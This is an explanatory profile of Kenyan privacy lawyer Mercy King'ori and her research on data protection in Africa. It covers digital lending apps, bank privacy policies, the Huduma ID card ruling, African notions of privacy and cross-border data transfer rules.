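# Mercy King'ori: Kenyan Researcher on Data Protection and AI Governance in Africa

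## Who is Mercy King'ori, and what is her job?

Mercy King'ori is a Kenyan lawyer who studies how African countries regulate the use of personal data. She works from Nairobi for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank based in Washington, DC, and leads its work on Africa. She writes mostly about privacy and data protection law in Kenya and across the continent. In 2024 she also wrote about the African Union's (AU) plan for developing and governing AI. According to the FPF staff page *Mercy King'ori*, she earned her law degree at Strathmore University in Nairobi in 2019 and has spent much of her time since on digital finance and digital identity systems.

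### Data protection law and why it reaches AI

Data protection law sets out when and how organisations may collect, use, share and keep personal data. It puts duties on the organisation that decides to use the data (the "data controller") and gives rights to the person the data describe (the "data subject"). The controller needs a legal ground for handling the data. The best known is consent, but a legal obligation or the need to protect someone's life can also be grounds.

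Kenya passed its first general data protection law, the Data Protection Act, in 2019. The Act requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks, before they handle data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. Kenya's High Court enforced this requirement in October 2021, when it reversed the government's decision to roll out a national digital identity card because officials had not done an assessment. King'ori analysed the judgment in the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID Card*.

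A data protection authority is the public body that enforces data protection law. Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report* describes them as independent bodies that protect people's fundamental rights, handle reports of data breaches and supervise how organisations apply the law. Kenya's authority is the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. Someone who believes an organisation has misused their data normally complains there before going to court. The Commissioner can issue enforcement and penalty notices, and the courts hear appeals against them.

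Many African countries passed a data protection law well before they had anyone to enforce it. FPF counted 33 countries with comprehensive laws in *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent*, its review of the plans of seven African authorities. Some of those countries had no working authority because they lacked money or political will, or because their governments had other priorities. Vincent Olatunji, who heads Nigeria's authority, has since put the numbers at over 40 countries with laws and more than 30 with independent regulators, according to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Nigeria Leads the Way*.

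These laws apply to AI because their definitions do not depend on the technology used. Kenya's 2019 Act covers any operation on personal data "whether or not by automated means", from collection and storage to alteration and erasure. A company processes personal data when it trains a model on customer records or feeds an applicant's details into a model to get a score. In the identity card analysis, King'ori gives the example of Kenyan lending apps, many of which decide who may borrow by scoring highly personal data. Some requested constant access to the user's location, and one requested access to the microphone. The lender needs a legal ground for using that data whether a clerk or a neural network produces the score.

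Many data protection laws also include rules on automated decision-making, where software decides something about a person, such as refusing a loan, with little or no human involvement. But these laws offer little protection against any harm from a model that uses no personal data, such as one that forecasts rainfall from satellite images.

### Her posts at FPF

King'ori has held at least two titles at FPF. She gave a talk in Copenhagen in November 2024 (University of Copenhagen, 2025, *New blog post by Mercy King'ori on the nuances of privacy*), and the university's notice for the event, *PRIVACY Challenge Seminar*, lists her as "Lawyer and Policy Analyst in Privacy and Data Protection". On 6 January 2025, she signed a letter to Kenya's data protection authority as "Policy Manager - Africa" (King'ori, 2025, *Comments on the Draft Data Sharing Code, 2024*).

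The promotion therefore probably came around the turn of that year, though it may have been somewhat earlier, since conference organisers are often slow to update a speaker's details. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still listed her as Policy Analyst for Africa on its speaker page, *Mercy King'Ori*, beside a panel from its 2025 summit.

By 2026 the sources agree that King'ori's title is Policy Manager for Africa. The Brussels conference on computers, privacy and data protection (CPDP) listed her under that title in March on its speaker page, *Mercy King'ori*. FPF's staff page did the same in August and placed her in the Global Privacy team. In September, FPF's page *The FPF Africa Team* named her as the leader of FPF Africa, which looks more like a description of her role than a third title.

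FPF's public biography of her doesn't include the date she joined or the date her title changed. FPF was publishing her work by the spring of 2022, though she may not have been on the staff yet. The identity card analysis mentions a Zimbabwean law of December 2021. In FPF's running list of its Africa posts, which has *Taking stock* at the top, the analysis comes before the review of African regulators. FPF dates that review to 12 May 2022 in *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent Report*.

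### What the work consists of

King'ori's main task is to monitor new laws and policies, court cases, regulators' decisions and how governments implement their laws in the main African jurisdictions. She writes analyses of what she finds, some alone and some with colleagues, including one of the AU's Data Policy Framework with Ulric Quee and Hunter Dorwart. FPF also publishes work on Africa under its own name.

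The small team writes for both companies and the officials who regulate them, and much of its work never reaches the public. An undated Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) job notice for another Africa analyst lists newsletter updates, briefs and reports for FPF's members, and training material and toolkits for regulators and other officials. The analyst would also help organise events and build up the continent's newer authorities. FPF wanted someone fluent in English and French who lived in West or East Africa, and offered an 18-month contract at US$45,000 to US$60,000 a year.

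The letter of January 2025 is a good specimen of the work with regulators. Kenya's authority had drafted a code on how organisations should share personal data, and the letter goes through it clause by clause, proposing changes and giving reasons:

- The draft barred recipients from re-identifying people in data stripped of identifying details. The letter asks for conditions under which they could, for instance where a company has a legal duty to detect fraud, subject to tests of necessity and proportionality.
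- On cross-border transfers, meaning the sending of personal data from one country to another, the draft relied on the data subject's consent. The letter points out that Kenya's existing regulations already allow other grounds. It gives the case of a telecoms company that shares network data with a security firm to stop a cyberattack, where asking every customer would make little sense.
- The draft also required organisations to notify the authority of transfers abroad. The letter asks which transfers this would cover, and suggests that companies keep records and produce them on request instead of reporting every transfer.
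- One suggestion is pure drafting. The code used "transferring entities" for anyone sharing data, while the regulations use the term for those sending data out of Kenya. The letter offers "primary entity".

King'ori signed the letter and is its contact person, but the letter presents the comments as FPF's, and it is unclear how much of the text she wrote alone.

FPF's main offering for companies is the FPF Africa Council. Membership costs US$5,000 a year and includes quarterly calls with regional experts, a monthly newsletter on privacy in Africa, invitation-only events with business leaders and policymakers, and direct access to FPF's specialists. FPF also tells prospective members that they can "influence FPF's activities".

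Her job also includes public speaking. In 2021 King'ori presented early findings on how refugees might consent to facial recognition at TILTing Perspectives, a technology law conference. In 2025 she spoke on a panel about Indigenous data privacy and sovereignty at the IAPP Global Privacy Summit. CPDP also lists her as a speaker, but doesn't name a panel or a year. She has recorded a discussion for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Data Protection Reforms in Africa*, with Ridwan Oloyede of the consultancy Tech Hive Advisory. They discussed why countries such as Nigeria, Angola and Botswana are revising their laws, and AI is one of the reasons.

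Africa's data protection regulators meet every year at the conference of the Network of African Data Protection Authorities. Nigeria hosted it in Abuja from 6 to 8 May 2025, according to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *NADPA-RAPDP Conference 2025* (2025). At the network's conference in Abidjan, FPF hosted a session with the US State and Commerce departments. Olatunji gave his count of African laws there and argued that free trade in Africa needs national data rules that work together. The Nigerian commission's account does not mention King'ori, so it is unknown whether she took part in the session.

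### What FPF is and who pays for it

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, academics, officials and civil society groups to discuss the uses of data and work out protections. FPF (2022) listed offices in Washington, Brussels, Singapore and Tel Aviv. In the job notice, it also listed a network of experts and partners in Kenya, India and Brazil.

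The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) gets its money from companies, foundations and government grants. Future of Privacy Forum (2019) reported support from 175 companies, the US National Science Foundation and private foundations. By August 2026, FPF asked US$35,000 for membership with a seat on its Advisory Board and US$100,000 or more for the top level, which included the Africa Council and consultations with FPF staff on the member's products. The cheapest level, at US$15,000, was open only to start-ups and non-profits. FPF's *Advisory Board* then included the chief privacy officer of Meta and senior privacy staff from Booking Holdings, Best Buy and Etsy, along with academics from Duke and Georgia Tech.

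Journalists and campaigners have argued for years that this money undermines FPF's claim to neutrality. Stoller (2019), in *Facebook, Google Donate Heavily to Privacy Advocacy Groups*, reported for Bloomberg Law that Facebook and Google had each given FPF US$25,000 in 2018. He noted that FPF, like both companies, wanted a federal privacy law that would override state laws. FPF's spokesman, Nat Wood, replied that no single company provided a significant share of its support and that leading foundations also supported it.

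The most detailed charge concerns the US state of Virginia, whose 2021 privacy law began as a draft by an Amazon lobbyist. The bill's sponsor, Dave Marsden, told Feathers and Ng (2022), for *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*, that he had relied on FPF's experts for neutral answers while drafting. Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland (2026) add in *Laboratories of Capture*, a report for the campaign group Issue One, that Amazon had referred Marsden to FPF and told him it helped fund FPF. At a committee hearing, Marsden introduced FPF's Stacey Gray as an expert who did not advocate for any industry. He mentioned "some corporate funding" but not that Amazon had referred him to FPF.

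FPF rejects the inference. "Donors do not set our policy agenda," its communications director, Nancy Levesque, told Feathers and Ng. She said large technology companies provided a "small percentage" of its funding. The reporters responded that technology companies made up more than 75 percent of the funders on FPF's list, and that two donors had supplied 66 percent of its grants and contributions in 2020.

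These numbers do not contradict Levesque's. Most of the listed funders can be technology companies even if the largest of those companies provide little of the total funding. The 66 percent is more troubling, because an organisation that depends so heavily on two donors has reason to care what they think. FPF did not answer when the reporters asked who the two donors were. If they were foundations, the figure does little to support the case against corporate money. The law professor Margot Kaminski, an outsider, also defended Gray, telling The Register (2022) that it was inaccurate to imply that Gray's views directly represented those of the big technology companies.

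FPF's public grants have also drawn criticism. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, demanded records of the awards FPF had received in 2024 from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. He accused FPF of using them to promote the Biden administration's AI agenda, a charge that fits poorly with the view of FPF as a mouthpiece for industry.

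All of this concerns American law and FPF's American staff, so it is not evidence about King'ori's work. But it is fair to ask the same question about the Africa team, which also advises regulators while companies pay for membership. The evidence from her letter on the Kenyan code is mixed. Fewer notifications and a way to re-identify data would make compliance easier for companies, and the letter openly cites that burden. But its request on consent is only that the authority follow regulations already in force. The letter describes FPF to the Commissioner as an organisation that brings together industry, academics and consumer advocates, and does not mention that companies help to fund it.

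## What did she study and research in Kenya?

King'ori wrote her final thesis at Strathmore on the state of privacy law in Kenya's internet banking industry, according to her Future of Privacy Forum staff page. The thesis does not appear to be online. Most of her work from the next two years continues on this subject, covering how banks and lenders handle customers' data and whether the customers have really agreed to it. The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), a research centre at Strathmore, published much of this work.

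When she began, Kenya had no general data protection law. The Data Protection Act came into force on 25 November 2019, but Kenya had no Data Protection Commissioner until 16 November 2020, according to the law firm DLA Piper. For almost a year, there was no commissioner to enforce the Act against lenders.

### Credit scoring before the Act

King'ori's *Big Data and Microfinance in Kenya* examines lenders that assess applicants using data from their phones instead of requiring collateral. Small businesses in Kenya have trouble borrowing partly because banks want collateral. The article is undated, but she signed it as a Bachelor of Laws student and described a data protection bill still in draft, so she wrote it in 2019 at the latest.

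An applicant installs the lender's app and lets it read data on the phone. Software uses the data to estimate how likely the person is to repay, which helps the lender decide whether to lend and how much. According to King'ori, Tala gathered 10,000 data points in a few seconds. Branch set the size of a loan using the applicant's GPS position, text messages, call log and contact list. Mobile money payments and exam scores could also count.

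She accepted that this brought credit to people who could not get it before, but complained that borrowers had no clear idea how lenders obtained, stored and shared the data. The campaign group Privacy International had made a similar complaint in 2017. KICTANet's *Fintech and Privacy (Kenya & India situation)*, a post on a Kenyan technology policy mailing list, quotes the group's finding that Tala and Branch used calls and texts "without the protections that might be expected for this data".

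The draft bill would have made companies get consent before processing personal data, and express consent before using it commercially. King'ori thought some companies had found a way around this before the bill passed. They made users accept the terms and conditions before using the product, and by accepting, users could give up the choice that the bill offered.

She wanted one law for all sectors. Companies should secure their databases, she argued, but Parliament could not leave the whole job of protecting privacy to them. She also thought rules for single industries were not enough, and gave the example of Interswitch, a payments company that followed a card-security standard written to international requirements.

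The student article does not discuss how the statute defines consent, and much depends on that definition. If a lender can get around a consent rule with a page of small print, putting the rule into a statute does not obviously help.

### Consent under the 2019 Act

King'ori took up the definition again in *The Data Protection Act as a tool for permitting innovation*, a later article, also undated, whose notes cite web pages she opened on 7 February 2020. Under the Act, consent must be express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed, and the person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The organisation using the data has to prove that it got consent. King'ori applied these rules to an audit of digital lenders that the research organisation FSD Kenya published in November 2019. All the lenders in the audit shared personal data with third parties, and most treated acceptance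 of their terms as consent to the sharing. King'ori concluded that they were in "gross violation" of the Act.

This largely closes the gap in her student article, at least on paper. A lender can no longer rely on a long document that the borrower scrolled past as proof of consent. The requirement that consent be "free" is harder to meet. Someone who needs money today and has no other lender may fully understand the terms and still have little choice, a problem the article does not discuss.

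She argued more broadly that data protection law can help new financial products grow, and she used the European Union as her model. An EU payments directive that took effect in 2018 required banks to share customers' account data with outside firms if the customer agreed, an arrangement known as open banking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, provided safeguards and gave people the right to move their data from one company to another. New firms then built services on data that banks had not previously shared.

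The comparison only partly supports her claim. The payments directive created the opening by forcing banks to share data, and King'ori cites no similar duty in Kenya's Act. She also predicted that only products that respected privacy would last, citing research in which most people turned down a smart thermostat that would track their movements at home. But she acknowledged that Kenyan borrowers were giving up far more than that for a loan.

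The article also overstates the role of consent. It says the GDPR requires consent before any processing, then correctly lists consent as one of several legal grounds. The emphasis had changed by 2025, when she signed an FPF letter objecting to a draft of Kenya's data-sharing code that relied on consent alone for transfers abroad.

### What seven lending apps could see

The most detailed evidence on lenders is CIPIT's *Privacy and Data Protection Practices of Digital Lending Apps in Kenya* (2021), which names no individual authors. FPF lists it among King'ori's publications, so she presumably contributed to it, but how much is unknown. Privacy International supported the research, according to CIPIT's *Report Launch*. The research was part of a wider project on digital identity that also covered the national identity card, whose rollout the High Court later stopped.

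The researchers picked seven apps that worked in Kenya, came from the Google Play Store and ranked among the country's ten leading lending apps. Three belonged to banking groups and four to lenders that take no deposits. For each app, they listed the permissions it required at installation and read the privacy policy. They then ran the apps on a Google Pixel phone and used Fiddler, a tool that intercepts web traffic, to record which servers each app contacted when it started.

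| App | Lender | Reads text messages | Reads contacts | Other access | Outside services contacted at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tala | Non-bank | Yes | Yes | Calendar, web history | Adjust, Braze, Amplitude, Google |
| Branch | Non-bank | Yes | Yes | Microphone | Facebook, Amplitude, AppsFlyer, Bugsnag, Google |
| OKash | Non-bank | Yes | Not listed | Can edit calendar and email guests | Google |
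| Lioncash | Non-bank | Yes | Yes | Wi-Fi connections | Facebook, Google |
| KCB | Bank | No | Yes | Can place calls | Google |
| Eazzy Banking (Equity) | Bank | No | Yes | Camera | Facebook, Branch Metrics, Google |
| Timiza (Absa) | Bank | No | Yes | Can place calls | Facebook, Google |

All seven apps could also get the phone's precise location, and they kept that access after installation. The clearest difference was in access to text messages, which all four non-bank apps could read and none of the bank apps could. Mobile money services in Kenya confirm payments by text, so an inbox is also a record of income and spending. A bank can often get the same information from the customer's account.

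CIPIT's discussion does not always match its data. CIPIT says that all seven apps read contacts, but its list of permissions shows OKash only finding accounts on the device. It also names Tala, KCB and Equity as the apps that connected to Google's user-location service, while its connection log shows Tala, Branch and OKash. The table above follows the detailed lists.

A more important limitation is that the test could not show what data the servers received. Kenyan law and some of the apps' terms prohibited intercepting communications, so the researchers recorded only which servers the apps contacted. CIPIT nonetheless concluded that the apps share borrowers' behavioural data with analytics companies, which later use it for marketing. This is plausible, because Adjust and Braze sell marketing tools, but an app may also contact an analytics service just to count its users or find out which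 buttons they press. Elsewhere CIPIT acknowledges that it could not establish whether anyone sold the data.

The choice of phone is a smaller limitation. The researchers could not get the necessary access to the Tecno, Itel and Infinix phones that are most popular in Kenya, so they ordered the Pixel from abroad. Popular phones come with apps that the owner cannot remove, and CIPIT left open whether those apps have any link to the lenders.

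CIPIT's comparison with the 2019 Act relies less on the traffic test. All seven lenders had a privacy policy, but only in English, and none told borrowers how long it kept their data. None had published a data protection impact assessment, though one may have done one without publishing it.

CIPIT classed credit scoring as automated decision-making, and the lenders also offered no explicit way to challenge such decisions. In April 2020, after the central bank cut non-bank digital lenders off from the credit reference bureaus, several lenders promptly reduced or suspended loan limits, even for customers who had always repaid on time. These customers did not know what their limits were based on and had nobody obvious to complain to.

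CIPIT wanted regulators to look beyond interest rates and credit listings to what lenders do with data. Kenya has since moved in that direction, with a 2021 amendment to the central bank's law, regulations in 2022, and a *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* (2024) from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), which sets out how data protection principles apply to these lenders. Kim and Duvendack's *Fintech for the poor?* (2025), which drew on interviews about the Kenyan market, still reported unfair treatment of borrowers.

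### What banks promised their customers

King'ori's part in the bank study is much clearer, because she is the first of its five named authors. *Data Protection in the Kenyan Banking Sector* (King'ori, Ondili and colleagues, 2021) scored 32 published data policies from 28 banks, counting Ecobank's five policies separately. CIPIT published the report, which does not state what position she held there.

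The team drew up 18 requirements from Kenya's Act, the GDPR and the OECD's privacy guidelines. Seven were about data collection, seven about the customer's rights and four about sharing data with others. A policy got 1 point for each requirement it omitted, 2 for each it covered unclearly or incompletely and 3 for each it covered fully, so totals could range from 18 to 54. The average was 34.2. The best policy scored 49, and the worst scored 18 because it omitted every requirement.

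Banks did best at explaining why they collected data, which 25 policies covered fully. They did worst on the right to object to an automated decision, which only four policies mentioned, two of them clearly. Only five mentioned what the bank would do after a data breach. Ten policies contained none of the seven customer rights, while eleven scored 17 or more out of 21 on them.

Consent was again a weak point. Most banks inferred it from use of the service, and none let a customer agree to some uses of data and refuse others. Under one policy, using the service meant agreeing "to waive your material privacy rights". King'ori had worried about this kind of clause as a student.

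The team also measured how hard the policies were to read, using the Flesch reading ease formula:

Score = 206.835 − (1.015 × average words per sentence) − (84.6 × average syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A policy that averages 25 words a sentence and 1.7 syllables a word scores about 38, close to the banks' average of 35.5. Someone with a year of secondary school can easily follow text that scores 60 to 70, but no policy scored that high. Even complete policies could be hard to read. The policies that ranked second and third overall both scored below 30, a level the authors considered easy only for graduates.

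These scores do not measure compliance with Kenyan law. The authors presented the study as a baseline and said that all the policies predated the Act, although their link to one bank's policy points to a file uploaded in December 2020. Their standard was also stricter than the Act in places. For example, it included a general right to erasure, which they took from the GDPR and noted was missing from the Kenyan law. They did not test what the banks did with the data, and some policies referred readers to in-house documents that were not public.

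### Small businesses, online traders and refugees

FPF also credits King'ori with a guide for small businesses, though the guide lists no author. CIPIT's *A Data Protection Guide for Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) in Kenya* (2020) explains the new duties in a few pages. Businesses should collect only the data they need and report a breach to the Commissioner within 72 hours. The penalty for breaking the law can reach five million shillings or one percent of turnover, whichever is lower.

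The guide sometimes oversimplifies. It tells owners that consent to a transfer abroad may be "implied", which seems to conflict with the Act's requirement of express consent and with King'ori's own reading of it. It also says that the law generally does not allow fully automated processing of personal data, but the Act's protection concerns decisions based solely on such processing, so it is unlikely to affect a shop that emails receipts automatically. Small businesses have had official guidance since November 2025, when the regulator published notes for eight sectors, according to CMS's *New Sector Specific Data Protection Guidelines* (2025).

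Her one listed piece on tax, *The Finance Act (2019) and the Online Marketplace*, written with Jaaziyah Satar, also concerns small traders. It examines a November 2019 law that applied income tax and value added tax to sales through digital marketplaces but left the method of collection to later regulations. King'ori and Satar asked the government to write rules that small sellers could afford to follow, since many had gone online to avoid paying for rent and permits. The revenue authority hoped to tax about 40,000 individual online traders.

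They warned that Uganda had lost three million internet users in the three months after it introduced a social media tax. The comparison is loose because Uganda charged people for using social media, while Kenya was taxing sales. Their complaint about the missing detail was better supported. The Conversation's *Kenya is moving aggressively to tax digital business* describes the 2019 rules as unclear about who would bear the tax, and those that took effect in January 2021 as far more detailed.

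Her 2021 conference talk on refugees and facial recognition extended her interest in consent beyond finance, but FPF's page doesn't include its findings. *Infrastructure of compassionate repression* (2021), based on interviews and focus groups in Kenya's Kakuma camp and the Eastleigh district of Nairobi, describes refugees challenging the official reasons for collecting their biometric data. Consent is probably even harder to secure from refugees than from borrowers, since a refugee who depends on registration for food or legal status can hardly refuse a scan.

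## What has she argued about privacy and data protection law in Africa?

### The Huduma card ruling

In November 2020, Kenya's interior ministry announced the rollout of the Huduma card, the country's first national digital identity card. It was the last stage of the National Integrated Identity Management System, which was meant to hold one record for every citizen and registered foreigner. Officials had begun collecting people's details, including biometric data, in March 2019, eight months before Kenya had a data protection law.

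In January 2020 the High Court had already let the government proceed with the scheme on condition that comprehensive rules came first, but it rejected the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates as intrusive and unnecessary. The ministry announced the card two days after Kenya got its first Data Protection Commissioner. Within a week the Katiba Institute, which litigates constitutional questions, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai asked the court to stop the rollout because nobody had done a data protection impact assessment.

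On 14 October 2021, the court reversed the decision to roll out the card and ordered an assessment before the government processed the data or issued any cards. It did not grant the outright ban the challengers had also asked for. King'ori begins her analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum by saying that the court declared the card unconstitutional, which goes further than these orders.

An assessment is most useful before a project starts, while officials can still change the design. It requires them to ask whether they need each kind of data, what harm could follow and how to prevent it. Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems* points out that an assessment can also identify schemes that should never go beyond the concept stage. Kenya's government had already gathered the biometric data by the time of the lawsuit.

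The government replied that the 2019 Act was never meant to cover this data. Laws do not usually apply to actions taken before the laws took effect, so the judge had to explain why this one should. The judge relied on Article 31 of Kenya's 2010 constitution, which already protected privacy. Parliament had passed the Act to give effect to that article, so the state's duty was older than the Act. The judge also asked which reading was fairer, and chose to "stand with the individual or the citizen against the might of the state".

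This reasoning works better for the general duty to respect privacy than for the specific duty to write an assessment, which did not exist before 2019. The court may not have needed this reasoning, because the ministry announced the card a year after the Act came into force and the judge could have treated issuing cards as a new use of the data.

King'ori thought the ruling could apply to much more than the card, because the judge had referred to any action by the state "or any other entity or person" that affected privacy. She thought the Act would probably also apply to information systems set up between 2010 and 2019, requiring organisations to assess the risky ones. She was less satisfied with the guidance on when an assessment is required. The Act requires one where the risk is high, but the judge did not say what made the card high-risk. Regulations drafted in 2021 listed high-risk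 uses but exempted civil registration bodies, which run identity schemes. The separate rules for those bodies say only that they may do an assessment if the Act requires it.

The case also affected who can go straight to court. The Data Protection Commissioner objected that Ghai should have complained first to the registration body and then to the Commissioner. The judge agreed, but let the Katiba Institute proceed because it was not a data subject and was acting in the public interest. King'ori welcomed this as a sign that the courts would not interfere with a young regulator. She also expected some tension, since the constitution lets people go to court when someone violates their rights.

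The ministry then did the assessment but did not publish it. King'ori expected the rollout to continue, but the government that took office in 2022 dropped the Huduma card and later introduced another digital identity card, the Maisha card.

### Does privacy have African roots?

Kenya had an intrusive identity document long before the Huduma card. In 1920 the British colonial government introduced the kipande, which recorded a man's fingerprints, area of residence and employment history. African men who worked on settler farms had to wear it around their necks. In *Looking Back to Forge Ahead*, a 2022 post for FPF, King'ori describes the kipande as a surveillance system in the modern sense. Political associations of the time denounced it as repression but did not frame their objection in terms of privacy. She regards this as a missed opportunity for communities to develop their own expectations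 of privacy.

In her post, she responds to the claim that Africans traditionally did not value privacy. Those who hold this view argue that many precolonial societies were communal, and that a person's identity in them depended on the group. If privacy is something individuals claim against others, they reason, a society without individualism would have little use for it.

King'ori disputes the premise, arguing that some people did leave communal life to pursue their own interests, and that societies that passed on their customs by word of mouth left few records of what they thought about privacy. She quotes a proverb of the Agikuyu, an East African people, which she translates as "Home affairs must not go into the open". She fairly calls such evidence "anecdotal". The proverb is also about keeping household matters from outsiders. It doesn't cover whether a daughter could keep a secret from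 her father, whereas data protection law gives rights to individuals.

She also traces how privacy entered African law. Constitutions written at independence, largely on European models, introduced the first formal right to privacy. Many post-independence leaders then scrapped those constitutions, and the right returned in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because lenders made bills of rights a condition of economic aid. Data protection laws came later and borrowed heavily from Europe. King'ori thinks this borrowing dealt a "serious blow" to any African conception of privacy, but she sees a case for it because Africans increasingly want protection from their own governments and the borrowed laws at least promise some.

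She returned to the subject in a November 2024 lecture at the University of Copenhagen's centre for privacy studies and in a post on the centre's research blog the following January. According to the university, she argued there that Western notions have often led people to misread African privacy norms, and that global concepts such as privacy must be grounded in local realities. This sounds firmer than the 2022 post, which left open whether Africa needed its own conception of privacy at all. But the wording is the university's, so her view may not have changed much.

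Legal scholars disagree on the same question. Alex Makulilo holds that privacy came to Africa from the West. Kinfe Yilma rejected this in a 2017 review of Makulilo's books, citing privacy clauses in African constitutions. Makulilo replied a year later that Yilma had not named a single African society with its own notion of privacy. Jimoh (2024), in *The quest for information privacy in Africa*, criticizes both. Jimoh argues that the constitutions prove little because the colonial powers shaped them, and that Makulilo's sources describe the origin of data privacy law, which covers only the processing of personal data and is much narrower than privacy.

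Jimoh then provides the evidence that Yilma had left out. Families in a traditional Yoruba compound in Nigeria shared a courtyard but had their own walled rooms. Among the Amhara of Ethiopia, even relatives would not enter a home without being acknowledged or escorted in. Jimoh also distinguishes privacy from autonomy. A woman who needs her mother-in-law's permission to join a medical study has lost some control over her life, but she may still have secrets.

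This distinction helps King'ori's case because it reconciles two of her claims, that people valued seclusion for centuries and that they imported their data protection statutes from the EU. The evidence for a continent-wide claim is still thin, though. Jimoh's examples come mostly from Nigeria, and a wall between two rooms may have had purposes other than privacy. King'ori herself warns that Africa "is not a monolith", which makes a single African conception of privacy hard to defend.

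Makulilo also disagrees with King'ori less than the dispute suggests. In *A Person Is a Person through Other Persons*, Makulilo (2016) calls privacy a "Western imported liberal concept" but rejects the general claim that Africans do not value it. In his account, traditional societies had little awareness of privacy and modern ones are trying to protect it. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the precolonial past, for which neither has much evidence.

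They also differ on how much to read into the absence of a right to privacy in the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. King'ori suggests that poor records may have led people to put some values into law and not others. The drafting history that Jimoh recounts points to a more deliberate choice. The first draft contained a privacy clause, but later drafts left it out, perhaps because the drafters found the idea too individualistic.

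### From communal rights to continental rules

King'ori found a few local elements in the newer African instruments. The main instrument is the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, which came into force in June 2023. It requires states to recognise the rights of communities when they write data protection laws. Two regional model laws also appear to allow class actions, in which a group sues together over a privacy violation. She noted that few national laws had followed.

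The AU's Data Policy Framework, a guide for governments rather than a treaty, was released in July 2022 and also favours collective privacy rights. In *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*, King'ori, Quee and Dorwart explain that the AU supports data sovereignty (a state's right to make its own rules about data) but discourages broad data localisation (rules that keep data inside the country). The AU also warns against relying too heavily on consent, which King'ori found to be the weak point when she studied Kenyan lenders and banks. IAPP's *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023) credits the analysis to King'ori alone, but FPF's page names all three authors.

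They describe the post as a summary and do not discuss the framework's problems, but others have. *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa* predicts in its abstract that states will ignore the framework as they ignored the Malabo Convention. CIPESA, a technology policy group based in Uganda, thought the biggest obstacle could be the politics of individual states, some of which routinely shut down the internet during elections.

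King'ori examined the obstacles in *RECs* (2024), a report on Africa's regional economic communities, the sub-regional groups through which the AU hopes to align national laws. She is the sole author, and Bianca Marcu edited it. The report compares the data protection frameworks that four of the eight communities had produced. Three of these frameworks drew directly on the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

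| Community | Framework | Legal force | Rule on sending data abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) | Supplementary Act, 2010 | Binding in theory | Restricts transfers to countries outside ECOWAS |
| Southern African Development Community (SADC) | Model law, 2012 | Voluntary | Also restricts transfers to members that have not adopted the model law |
| Economic Community of Central African States (ECCAS) | Model law, 2013 | Voluntary | Restricts transfers to countries outside ECCAS |
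| East African Community (EAC) | Cyberlaw framework, 2010 | Voluntary | None |

She concludes that these harmonisation efforts also produced some of the fragmentation. A government drafting a law could choose between its region's text and the Malabo Convention, and the two often differed in small ways that mattered. For example, many African identity systems depend on biometric data, but the convention does not define it. Zambia's law defines it, but Ghana's does not. The convention's reach was also limited. By King'ori's count, nineteen countries had signed it by early 2024, and her list includes neither Kenya nor Nigeria.

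### Why data does not move easily

These differences matter most when personal data crosses a border. King'ori wrote a brief on such transfers, *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa*, in June 2025, after FPF discussed a draft with participants at its side event in Abuja. King'ori (2025) divides African countries into two groups. Countries in the first group have no general rules on transfers, either because their data protection law omits them or because they have no such law, though rules for particular industries may still apply. Countries in the second group restrict transfers, including those to other African countries.

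The division is crude because the second group combines countries that require a company to show it has safeguards with countries that require it to get a permit. The brief also does not give the number of countries in either group. It is more useful on the tools companies can use where restrictions apply.

The most common basis for sending data to another country is a finding of adequacy, in which a data protection authority decides whether that country's law protects people well enough. African authorities have no shared method for this, so each sets its own tests, even though their laws are similar. In Nigeria, the High Court annulled a list of approved countries at least partly because the assessment behind it had not followed the legal criteria. In Mauritius, the authority can still ask the sender to prove that its safeguards work, even after a positive finding. Adequacy findings also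 require a functioning authority, and the Future of Privacy Forum review of regulators' plans, which names no author, found that some countries had none.

Standard contracts avoid the need to judge a whole country. The regulator approves a set of clauses in advance, and the sender and recipient sign them. The recipient must then protect the data to an agreed level, whatever its local law requires. Many African laws mention these clauses, but King'ori found that only Rwanda had published any, in February 2024. Companies elsewhere have to write their own and hope the regulator accepts them.

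Certification, in which an independent body checks a company's practices and vouches for them to regulators abroad, is even less developed. No African country had a working scheme, because none had the bodies to accredit and supervise the certifiers. Seychelles recognised the method in its 2023 law, and Nigeria has announced plans to join an international certification forum.

The remaining option is to use the exceptions, which allow a transfer when, for instance, the customer consents or a contract cannot be carried out without it. King'ori considers it risky to rely on them for routine business because lawmakers meant them for unusual cases and regulators have said little about their limits.

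### From Kigali to Nairobi

The annex to her brief compares the rules on transferring personal data abroad in five countries, including Rwanda and Kenya. A payments company with customers in both countries, for example, might want to keep its Rwandan records in Nairobi. Rwandan law requires it to store personal data in Rwanda unless it holds a registration certificate authorising storage abroad. When it registers, it must list the countries to which the data may go. It must also tell its customers about the transfer and sign a written contract with the recipient. The Rwandan authority can demand proof of compliance or suspend the transfer.

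According to the annex, the company must also prove that it has suitable safeguards and then get the authority's permission for the transfer itself. This may overstate the rule, because the annex also describes the same article as a list of lawful grounds that includes consent. A company that relies on consent might therefore not need this second permission, though it would still need the certificate. Anyone convicted of an unlawful transfer faces a fine and one to three years in prison.

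If the company sends its Kenyan records to Kigali, it chooses one of the grounds for transfer in the 2019 Act, tells its customers and puts in place safeguards that the Data Protection Commissioner can review. Kenya does not generally require data to be stored in the country, although the minister can order certain data to be processed locally to protect the state's strategic interests or revenue. The annex lists an administrative fine for violations but no prison term for unlawful transfers.

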